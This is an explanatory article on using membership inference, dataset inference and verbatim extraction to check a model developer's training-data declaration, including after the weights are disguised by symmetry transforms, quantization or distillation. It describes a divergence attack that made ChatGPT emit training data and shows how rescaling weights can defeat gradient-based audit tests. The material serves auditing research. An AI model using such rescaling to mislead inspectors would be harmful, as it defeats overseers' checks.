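# Membership and dataset inference as evidence of a model's training data after its weights have been disguised

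## What the inspector holds and what can be asked

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a developer trained a model on a particular text, and dataset inference tests the same for a whole collection of texts. Researchers developed these tests to measure privacy leaks and catch stolen models, but an inspector can also use them. The inspector receives a finished language model and a declared corpus, which is the data the developer says it trained the model on, and has to judge whether the statement is true. The developer may have altered the weights since training by rearranging them (some rearrangements leave every output unchanged), training further on other text, storing them at lower precision (quantization), or training a new model to imitate the old one (distillation). The weights may then reveal little about their history, but what the model computes still depends on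 the text used to train it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a developer that trains on a dataset D*. If D* breaks the inspector's rules, the developer declares another dataset D, but only if it expects the lie to go undetected, so an imperfect test can still deter lying. A developer may also overclaim, for instance by declaring safety training that never took place. The inspector could check the declaration by repeating the training run and comparing the results, but this takes as much compute as the original run, and hardware noise prevents an exact match even when the developer is honest.

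The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to declare their training content in a public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Providers name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10% of internet domains by volume scraped, and identify the models whose output they used for distillation. They need not disclose individual works or the proportions of the mix. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models and impose such fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests from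 the AI Office, which enforces these rules, to 24 August. But the Commission's notice states that the AI Office will not check whether a provider used specific content, so anyone who wants that checked needs another method.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

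Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer, so the usual measure is the average of their natural logarithms, called the log-likelihood and given in nats per token. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the product is 0.0125 and the log-likelihood is −1.46 nats per token. A more predictable text has a log-likelihood closer to zero.

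The weights are the numbers that fix this computation, about a billion of them in a small model. Training runs the model over a passage, takes the negative logarithm of the passage's probability as the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the passage more probable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the optimal way to minimize this loss would be to memorize the next token for every prefix in the training set. Real models stay far from that optimum because each passage contributes only one of many small shifts, and later shifts partly undo it.

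The effect of training on a document can be measured. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the official 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired documents matched for source, length and difficulty, chose by coin flip which of each pair went into training, and compared the result with the institute's own run, which was identical except at the substituted positions. Over 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure raised log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token relative to the held-out partner, making each token about 2.2% more probable. Over a thousand tokens that compounds to a factor of roughly four billion, but even this isn't decisive, because two documents of equal length can easily differ by far more when one is more predictable than the other. Most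 of the difficulty in this subject comes from separating the small effect of training from that much larger variation.

### Memorization, extraction and the two kinds of inference

Memorization, broadly, is any trace of a particular training text in a model's behavior. More strictly, a model has memorized a passage when someone can get the model to output it. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some prompt. Extraction means getting a model to output long verbatim passages of its training data. Their paper brought extraction to large language models by recovering hundreds of such passages from GPT-2.

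Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked only whether a given record was in the training data. They trained imitation models on known training sets to learn how outputs differ between members (records in the training data) and non-members. This method works even if the model never reproduces a record verbatim.

Dataset inference pools such weak signals over many texts. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) introduced it in *Dataset Inference* as a way to show that a suspect image classifier was derived from an owner's private data. In a simplified model with 50,000 training examples, they calculated that a verdict on a single example would be right about 53% of the time, while a verdict on the whole training set would almost never be wrong. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models in *LLM Dataset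 Inference*.

### How to read a test result

Suppose an inspector scores each text by how much higher its log-likelihood is under the model being tested than under a reference model that was not trained on that text. Scores are in hundredths of a nat per token. Four known members score 9, 6, 5 and 3. Four known non-members score 7, 4, 2 and 1. A text whose membership is unknown scores 8.

The inspector starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that stands unless the evidence overturns it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) takes non-membership as the null, so a text becomes a suspected member only on sufficient evidence. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a score at least as high as the one observed. The inspector can calculate it by ranking the new text's score against those of known non-members.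 If the new text scores higher than four non-members, its p-value is 0.2, because a non-member drawn from the same population would rank first one time in five. That is weak evidence of membership, but a text that ranked first against 99 non-members would have a p-value of 0.01.

If the inspector flags every text that scores above 4.5, it catches three of the four members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but catches only one member. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Here the member scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

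These invented scores are close to real ones. With the twin as reference model, Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.767 for documents that entered training once, but a TPR of only 3.8% at an FPR of 1%. A test with a respectable AUC can therefore still miss about 96 of every 100 members when false accusations must be rare.

For a collection, the corresponding quantity is power, the probability that the test detects training that took place. Power grows with the number of texts because averaging reduces chance variation but not the effect of training. In the OLMo experiment, the difference within a pair averaged 0.0221 with a standard deviation of 0.0309, a ratio of about 0.71. Averaging over n pairs multiplies that ratio by √n. For 80% power at an FPR of 5%, the ratio must reach about 2.49, so n must be at least (2.49/0.71)², or 12.3. Thirteen matched pairs are therefore enough, although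 the same scores could rarely show whether one document was used in training.

A negative result is much harder to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats AI audits as hypothesis tests, stresses that a test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it. When a test fails to reject non-membership, the developer may not have used the text, or the test may have lacked the power to detect its use.

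### Three claims about a declaration

An inspector might want to establish that the developer used a dataset it declared. Rejecting non-membership then helps the developer, who therefore has a reason to hand over whatever makes the test stronger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof, and so who gains by disclosing evidence. A positive result shows only that some of the dataset entered training. The developer may still have left much of it out, which Choi and colleagues call data subtraction. They note that subtraction can hide the use of undeclared data, because a developer who replaces declared data with undeclared data keeps the total amount of data as declared.

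An inspector can also test the claim that the developer used a particular dataset missing from the declaration, such as a publisher's archive or a benchmark's test questions. The calculation is the same, but the developer's incentives are reversed. Rejecting the null hypothesis now counts against the developer, who does best by supplying as little as possible, so the inspector has to find both the suspect texts and comparable non-members without the developer's help. A false positive would be a false accusation, so the inspector should insist on a lower FPR.

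The claim that the developer used nothing undeclared is much broader, because it covers every text outside the declaration, and a membership test needs a text to score. Choi and colleagues simulated the problem by adding undisclosed data to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% from a different one. Their memorization test detected neither addition, since it could score only the declared texts. Ruling out a list of suspected texts, however long, still leaves the unlisted ones untested. Protocols for what Choi and colleagues call Proof-of-Training-Data address this problem using records of the training run, which an inspector with only the finished weights does not have.

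### What each kind of access permits

Papers use the usual labels for access inconsistently, so it is safer to list what the inspector can obtain. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" for an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs, "grey-box" for one who can also see some internal quantities such as sampling probabilities, "white-box" for full access to weights and gradients, and "outside-the-box" for access to code, documents and training data. Niu and colleagues call their auditor black-box even though it obtains the probability of every token, which Maini and colleagues (2024) class as gray-box access.

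| What the inspector has | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Text output only | Extraction, with a search for the output in known text |
| Token probabilities | Membership scores for single texts; dataset inference over many |
| Weights | Everything above, plus tests on gradients and activations, and further training |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Tests of when a text entered training |
| The corpus itself | Scoring of the declared texts |
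| A reference model | Correction for how predictable each text is |
| Known non-members | P-values and a measured false-positive rate |

An inspector can sometimes expose training data from text output alone, even when the model has been trained to behave as an assistant. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate by getting it to depart from its chatbot style. An inspector who has the weights can use the same attack, and can also compute every token's probability by running the model once over a text. The weights also allow gradient tests that require white-box access, such as the GradAudit method from *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026). A developer who fears leaks need not hand over a copy of the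 weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any computation on a system but cannot copy its parameters.

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, can hold a stronger trace of a text than the finished weights, because the trace fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure the memorization of a text as the average loss on validation texts minus the loss on that text. They find that, on average, memorization peaks at the checkpoint just after the model trains on the text and then declines. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted during the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

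A summary of the training corpus in the Commission's format names datasets and domains but contains no texts to score. An inspector can download the public datasets, though perhaps not in the version the developer used. Licensed and private data would normally have to come from the developer.

The usefulness of token probabilities depends heavily on the reference model. Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.519 from log-likelihood alone. Subtracting the log-likelihood under the published checkpoint from which the training stage began raised the AUC to 0.603. Using a reference model trained by the same recipe on the same data in a different order raised it to 0.745, close to the 0.767 from the exact twin, which no real inspector would have. Testing a collection with 80% power took 87 matched pairs with the published checkpoint and 14 with the retrained model. A developer who discloses its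 recipe and data mixture therefore makes its model much easier to test, provided someone pays for the second training run.

Known non-members have to resemble the suspect texts in everything except membership. Training on some scientific papers raised the log-likelihood of other papers, which neither model had trained on, by 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that membership itself added for papers. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 such unused papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Larger collections do not correct this error. For a dispute with an author, Maini and colleagues (2024) propose using the author's own unpublished drafts as the comparison set. In an inspection, it also matters who chooses the non-members, because a developer defending its declaration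 could offer texts that are hard for any model to predict, which would make the declared data look memorized by comparison.

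## Why rearranging the weights leaves the evidence in place

A developer can change every number in a model's weight file without changing what the model computes. An inspector who compared the old and new files number by number would take them for unrelated models. But a membership test that uses only the model's outputs would give the same result on both, because their outputs are the same.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry of a network as a transformation g of the weights θ that satisfies f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x, where f is the function the network computes. A symmetry is also called a function-preserving transformation.

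### A network with two neurons

A small example is the network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 5·ReLU(x + 2), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU term is a neuron with an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight. At x = 1 the network outputs 2·2 + 5·3 = 19.

Swapping the two neurons gives 5·ReLU(x + 2) + 2·ReLU(3x − 1), which is still 19 at x = 1 because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Multiplying the weight and bias inside ReLU(x + 2) by 10 and its outgoing weight by 1/10 then gives 0.5·ReLU(10x + 20) + 2·ReLU(3x − 1), which at x = 1 is 0.5·30 + 2·2 = 19. The output is also unchanged at every other x, since ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). The list of weights in the file changes from 3, −1, 2, 1, 2, 5 to 10, 20, 0.5, 3, −1, 2, so all six numbers differ.

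### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, keeps a vector x, called the residual stream, for each token. Its layers take these vectors as input and add their results back to them. A feed-forward layer adds φ(xW₁ + b)W₂, where φ is an activation function such as ReLU. An attention head has four matrices, Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). It scores the relevance of token j to token i as xᵢQ(xⱼK)ᵀ, which equals xᵢQKᵀxⱼᵀ, then adds an average of the vectors xⱼVO, weighted by those scores. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the head's behavior depends only on the products QKᵀ and VO, so anyone can change the individual matrices without affecting the head's behavior, provided the changes cancel in these products.

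| Transformation | Change to the weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permuting hidden neurons | W₁ → W₁P, b → bP, W₂ → PᵀW₂ | P is a permutation matrix |
| Rescaling across a ReLU | W₁ → W₁D, b → bD, W₂ → D⁻¹W₂ | D is diagonal with positive entries |
| Reordering heads | Each head's Q, K, V and O move together | None |
| Changing the query–key basis | Q → QM, K → K(M⁻¹)ᵀ | M is invertible; position encodings can restrict it |
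| Changing the value–output basis | V → VN, O → N⁻¹O | N is invertible |
| Rotating the residual stream | Embeddings E → ER; input matrices W → RᵀW; output matrices W → WR; final output head H → RᵀH | R is orthogonal; normalization gains are folded in |

Permutation alone gives an enormous number of equivalent files. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, has 5,632 hidden neurons in each feed-forward layer, and the number of ways to order the neurons in one layer has more than 18,000 digits.

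Rescaling weights across the activation preserves the output with ReLU but not with GELU, a smooth alternative that many models use. Llama-style models allow a different rescaling because their feed-forward layers multiply a gate branch by an "up" projection before a "down" projection returns the result to the residual stream. Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying one channel of the up projection by c and dividing the matching row of the down projection by c leaves the output unchanged, provided the gate stays fixed.

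Many models encode a token's position in attention by rotating its query and key vectors (rotary embedding, or RoPE). That rotation comes between Q and Kᵀ in the product, so most choices of M no longer cancel. Kim notes that rescaling, Q → cQ and K → K/c, still cancels. Where several query heads share one key matrix, they must all use the same c. Position encoding does not affect the value–output change.

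The last row of the table relies on a property of RMSNorm, which normalizes the stream before each layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, and rotation preserves length. So RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R, and each layer's weights can be changed to undo the rotation of its input and reapply it to its output. *SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem, and *GLF-Q* (2026) shows that it remains exact with the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. After normalizing, most models multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks the equality because a rotation mixes the coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) solves this by first multiplying the gains into the adjacent matrices. In models that use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, the subtraction must be moved into neighboring matrices too. *ARO*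 (2026) adds that the embeddings, every layer and the output head must all share the same R, whereas a developer can permute or rescale each layer separately.

Only some shuffles of the weights preserve a model's output. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tested all 40,320 joint permutations of the eight internal coordinates of two attention heads, each of width four. The output stayed the same to within 10⁻⁹ for exactly the 1,152 permutations that kept each head's coordinates together.

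These transformations also have ordinary uses. *SliceGPT* rotates a model to delete rows and columns from its matrices, and *QuaRot* rotates a model to make four-bit quantization more accurate. An inspector who finds rearranged weights therefore shouldn't take them as a sign of deception.

### Why output-based tests cannot change

Suppose two weight settings θ and θ′ compute the same function. A test based on outputs alone runs the model on some inputs x₁, …, xₘ and calculates a statistic

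S(θ) = s(f(θ, x₁), …, f(θ, xₘ); r),

where r stands for everything else the test uses, such as the known non-members, the reference model's scores and any random numbers. Replacing θ with θ′ leaves every argument of s as it was, because f(θ, xᵢ) = f(θ′, xᵢ) for each i. So S(θ) = S(θ′).

A test may also choose each input based on earlier outputs. The first input is the same for both weight settings, so the first output is too, and so is every later input and output. If the model generates text by sampling, each possible text has the same probability under both settings, so the test statistic has the same distribution. The test's p-values, false-positive rate and power therefore carry over.

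The proof applies to any symmetry, so it doesn't require a complete list of the symmetries of transformers, which nobody has. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) works out the full symmetry group of multi-head attention but leaves that of a whole transformer block to future work. The proof also covers the "hidden" symmetries of ReLU networks that Zhao and colleagues describe, which neither permutation nor rescaling accounts for.

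This invariance to rearranging the weights applies to log-likelihoods, differences from a reference model, dataset inference and extraction. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) make it explicit by defining a language model as a probability distribution over strings, so their test does not use the weights. Invariance does not make a test more accurate, so a test that performs at chance on the original weights will also perform at chance on the rearranged ones.

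### Tests that depend on how the weights are written

An inspector who has the weights can calculate scores that outputs alone don't determine, and the proof does not protect these. One example comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MoPe*. They expected the loss ℓ on a training text to rise more sharply than the loss on other texts when the weights move slightly, so they add random noise to the weights and measure the average increase:

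MoPe(x) = E[ℓ(θ + ε, x) − ℓ(θ, x)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise is isotropic, so every weight receives the same amount on average. For small σ, the score is approximately σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Another score is the norm (length) of the loss gradient, which measures how much a training step on the text would change the weights. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) trains a classifier on gradient norms from different layers to separate members from non-members.

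Permutation and rotation preserve both scores because each replaces θ with Uθ for some orthogonal matrix U. The gradient becomes U∇ℓ, which has the same length as ∇ℓ, and isotropic noise has the same distribution after multiplication by U. There are two exceptions. First, rotation preserves the gradient's Euclidean length, but *Pandora's White-Box* also uses the sum and the maximum of the gradient's absolute entries, which rotation generally changes. Second, the gains must be folded in before a rotation, and folding them in is a rescaling, which this argument does not cover.

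Rescaling can reverse the order in which these scores rank two inputs, as the two-neuron network shows. The neuron ReLU(3x − 1) is inactive at both x = −1 and x = 0, so only the other neuron contributes to the gradient. In the original network, the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights is (x + 2)² + 25x² + 25, which is 51 at x = −1 and 29 at x = 0. After the rescaling by 10, it is (10x + 20)² + 0.25x² + 0.25, which is 100.5 at x = −1 and 400.25 at x = 0. The outputs are still 5 and 10, but x = 0 now has the larger gradient.

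The ranking by noise score reverses too. If the loss is half the squared error, the trace of the Hessian equals the same sum of squares, because the output is linear in each individual weight. The gradient of the loss is the error times the gradient of the output, so when the two inputs have equal errors, their ranking by the length of the loss gradient also reverses.

Kim derives the general rule for a pair of matrices such as Q and K. If their squared gradient norms are a and b, rescaling the pair by c changes the total to ac² + b/c², which has a minimum of 2√(ab) and no maximum. A developer can therefore make one head's contribution far larger than the rest of the gradient. Kim also measured the effect in 66 audits of attention layers in text classifiers, using a rule from privacy-preserving training that reduces an example's gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold. A membership test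 that flags texts by gradient norm sorts them the same way. Rescaling the heads changed the rule's decision for a median of 20.8% of examples, and for 50% in the worst case, while every predicted label stayed the same.

Some of those reversals occurred because gradients grew overall while Kim kept the threshold at the original median. An inspector who recalibrated the threshold on known non-members would correct for that, but not for changes in how the texts rank.

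One repair multiplies the gradient norm of each block of weights by the block's own norm, so that c and 1/c cancel. In the two-neuron network, the squares of the blocks' scores sum to 275 at x = −1 and 225 at x = 0, before and after the rescaling. Another repair rescales each pair so that its two matrices have equal norms before taking the gradient. When Kim did this to eight public checkpoints, the scales needed were between 0.837 and 1.077, so a pair that needs a factor of 10 would suggest that someone, or some compression tool, had rescaled it. Kim tested these repairs on choosing which heads to remove, so an inspector would still have to check how well the corrected scores separate members from non-members.

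Using the weights may not be worth the extra work, because an inspector who relies on outputs seems to lose little. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) found that gradient norms raised the AUC but did not improve results at the low false-positive rates that an accusation requires. Li and colleagues reported a higher AUC for MoPe than for the plain loss on models of up to 2.8 billion weights. But *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested both on three models trained on instruction data, and MoPe scored lower on all three, with 0.61, 0.92 and 0.75 against 0.97, 0.94 and 0.88 for the loss.

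### Checking that a transformation was exact

An inspector who tests a rearranged model from scratch doesn't need to know it was rearranged. The inspector does need to compare the two versions when a developer claims that a new file is equivalent to one already tested. Kim runs both versions on the same inputs, records the largest difference between corresponding logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), and counts how often the most likely next token changes. Computers round their arithmetic, so the differences are rarely zero even for a transformation that is exact on paper. Multiplying by 10 causes rounding, though multiplying by a power of two usually doesn't, and even a permutation can change the last digits by altering the order of a sum.

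For TinyLlama the largest logit difference was 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. If no logit moves by more than δ, a token's log-probability can move by at most 2δ, because its own logit and the normalizing sum can each contribute up to δ. Rounding could therefore shift TinyLlama's log-likelihood by at most 0.00012 nats per token, under 1% of the 0.0221 that one exposure added in the OLMo experiment. Ordinary variation between training runs is much larger than the shift from rounding. Banaei and colleagues compared two OLMo runs with different random seeds on documents that neither had trained on, and found that the differences had a standard deviation of 0.0075.

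Kim's worst case was GPT-2-medium, with a logit difference of 6.45 × 10⁻³. The same bound gives 0.0129 nats, more than half the effect of an exposure. A text's average log-likelihood would shift that much only if every token shifted as much as the worst one and in the same direction, which is very unlikely. The inspector can measure the actual shift by comparing the two versions' average log-likelihoods.

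Two models that give the same outputs on some inputs may differ on others. Zhao and colleagues describe transformations that preserve a network's outputs on a chosen batch of data but not on other data. The inspector should therefore choose the inputs and include the texts that the membership test will score, because the invariance proof requires equal outputs only on the inputs the test uses. An inspector who has both weight files can also compare the products QKᵀ and VO, which should match in any head that the developer only rescaled.

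### When the function changes as well

Quantization, further training and distillation all change what the model computes, so the proof above no longer applies. A weaker result does. Let B record whether a text was in the training data, let θ be the original weights, and let θ′ be the result of processing θ in a way that makes no further use of B. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(B; θ′) ≤ I(B; θ),

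where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about B.

Suppose a test on the processed weights θ′ identifies 30% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anyone who holds the original weights θ can process them the same way and then apply that test, with the same error rates. So the best test on the original weights must be at least as good as the best test on the processed ones. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) apply this inequality to distillation in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, treating the student model as a processed version of its teacher.

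The inequality holds in both directions for a fixed, invertible rearrangement, so the rearrangement preserves the information exactly. Rescaling the two-neuron network therefore lost no information, even though it changed how the inputs rank by gradient norm.

The condition about B matters because processing that has fresh access to the training data can strengthen the evidence. This happens if the developer fine-tunes on the text again or picks the fine-tuning data according to what was in the original corpus. A developer could even manufacture evidence for a dataset it had falsely declared by training on it briefly at the end. The inequality also sets no lower limit on the evidence that remains, and processing can erase it altogether.

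It also concerns the best possible test, which inspectors don't have. Banaei and colleagues raised their detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%, at the same false-positive rate, by dividing each document's score by an estimate of its own noise. The model had not changed, so the original score must not have used all the available information. Processing a model can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's outputs reveal two numbers for each text: a baseline for how predictable the text is, and a log-likelihood equal to that baseline plus 0.02 if the text is a member. A member with a baseline of −3.00 has a log-likelihood of −2.98, and a non-member with a baseline of −2.50 stays at −2.50, so a test that uses only log-likelihood wrongly ranks the non-member as the likelier member. If processing happened to subtract the baseline, the two would score 0.02 and 0, and the same test would rank them correctly.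 The processing would have added no information, because the inspector could have subtracted the baseline from the original outputs.

A student model cannot contain more information about its teacher's training data than the teacher's answers do, but Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training on those answers may make the information easier to find. A test that improves after quantization or fine-tuning is therefore not a sign of a mistake, and an inspector may deliberately process a model before testing it. But the inspector must choose the processing before seeing the suspect texts' scores, because trying several versions and keeping the most incriminating result would raise the false-positive rate.

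## Extracting memorized passages

Extraction gives evidence that anyone can check by comparing a long passage from the model with the same passage in a document. The inspector usually starts with a text that they know or suspect is training data. They take 100 consecutive tokens from it, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and compare the 50 tokens it generates next with the real ones (the suffix).

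### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

Whether extraction succeeds depends on how each next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a prefix has only one continuation, and greedy extraction succeeds if that continuation equals the suffix. The method needs only text output, but it misses many memorized passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* with Meta's Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation departs slightly from the book, so greedy extraction fails. Sampling each token according to its probability instead produces the exact suffix about one time in seven.

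Probabilistic extraction computes that chance, p, by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens, each given all the text before it, so the inspector doesn't have to generate any text. Researchers usually compute p for top-k sampling with k = 40, which restricts each choice to the 40 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A suffix with any token outside the top 40 has a probability of zero. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. That threshold is strict, because the 50 suffix tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 to reach it (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001).

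An inspector who can't see token probabilities has to estimate p, the chance that one attempt produces the passage, by sampling. To have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once, the inspector needs about 300 attempts if p is 1%, and about 3,000 if p is 0.1%.

Requiring an exact match can also be too strict, because the inspector's copy of a document may differ from the developer's in spacing or punctuation. Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a few token edits of the suffix. There are too many to list, and a reliable estimate by sampling can take 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) instead use beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. Adding up the exact probabilities of the finished continuations within five edits of the suffix gives a lower bound on the total, and takes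 about as much computation as 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact suffix. With the larger Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of the book passed the 0.1% threshold only when near-verbatim continuations were counted. In 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero, and typical differences were as small as a space after a dash.

The same researchers compared the methods on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. Greedy extraction succeeded for 0.61% of the passages, probabilistic extraction for 1.42%, and near-verbatim probabilistic extraction for 2.57%. On 5,000 passages from after the training cutoff, the rates stayed near zero. Using token probabilities and allowing small edits therefore raised the success rate about fourfold, but still missed more than 97% of the training passages.

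### Why the minimum is 50 tokens

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens to exclude chance matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts 50 tokens at roughly 37 words. If a model has never seen a passage but gives its tokens an average probability of 0.5, the chance that it produces 50 of them exactly is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. For ten tokens, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages if a new one starts every ten characters. An inspector who sampled one continuation for each would expect about 26 ten-token matches by chance and practically no 50-token ones.

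An average of 0.5 is, if anything, a high estimate for fiction the model hasn't seen. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on about 62,000 passages from a novel published after the model was trained. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable suffix had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, or just under 0.5 per token, even with prefixes of up to 800 tokens.

Boilerplate, however, is easy to predict. If a model gives each token of a standard legal notice a probability of 0.9, the chance of it producing 50 in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That is above the 0.1% threshold, so the notice would count as extracted even if it was not in the training data. Bringing the chance down to 10⁻¹⁵ would take about 330 tokens. The inspector therefore cannot rely on a fixed length alone and has to measure how predictable each kind of text is.

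### Controls

The most useful control is a set of comparable texts that the model cannot have seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a formal test by ranking the suspect passage's p among those of unseen passages with the same source, format and length. The rank gives a p-value. With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or 0.02%, so an inspector who wants a lower false-positive rate needs more unseen passages.

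One study tested greedy extraction on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training cutoff. With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the trained passages and 1.84% of the later ones (the false-positive rate), so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be chance. With 50-token suffixes, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% reflects a single later passage, which turned out to have a copy in the training data.

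Unseen texts also show where to set the threshold for p. A ten-token suffix needed a probability of at least 0.95 to count as evidence of memorization, while a 50-token suffix needed only 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. The threshold for books was even lower. The researchers paired four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older sources, the most probable passages in the newer books had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. With a threshold based on these values, the model had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, compared with 14.3% under the fixed threshold of 0.1%. The lower threshold is less secure because it depends on the highest value in one comparison book and its false-positive rate has not been measured. But after it was raised by five orders of magnitude, 28.4% of the book still counted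 as memorized.

Most of these extra passages would never appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% certainty, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text passed the memorization threshold, but only 12.3% would appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A court worried about copying might care only about the 12.3%, while an inspector who wants to know what the developer trained on can use the full 68.5%, but only with access to token probabilities.

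A second control tests the same text on a different model. If a model that never trained on a book can also reproduce a passage from it, the passage is either predictable or available elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From Coates's book, Phi 4 produced the copyright notice, a list of page numbers, and quotations from Malcolm X, the King James Bible and Barack Obama, but none of Coates's own prose. The control model should be about as capable as the model under test, since a weaker one would predict all text less well.

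The prompt also needs checking, because it can supply the passage being tested. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in the prompt, and it repeated 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 unseen ones at the same rate. Prompts found by automated search have a similar problem. One such method got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training.

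A summary used as a prompt can also reveal some of a passage's wording, though less obviously. Cooper imagines a prompt that says Frodo and his companion Sam decided one night to go down to the marsh. A capable model that was never trained on the book could expand this into a sentence that shares eight consecutive words with it. Cooper raises the point in a dispute over extraction after fine-tuning, but it applies to any model. The remedy is to write prompts in exactly the same way for texts the model hasn't seen and measure how often they produce such matches.

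### Books from open-weight models

To measure how much of a book a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues (2025) moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time and computed p at each step. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that are in at least one extracted suffix. They did this for 14 models with downloadable weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew half of the books at random and picked the others, which included well-known titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

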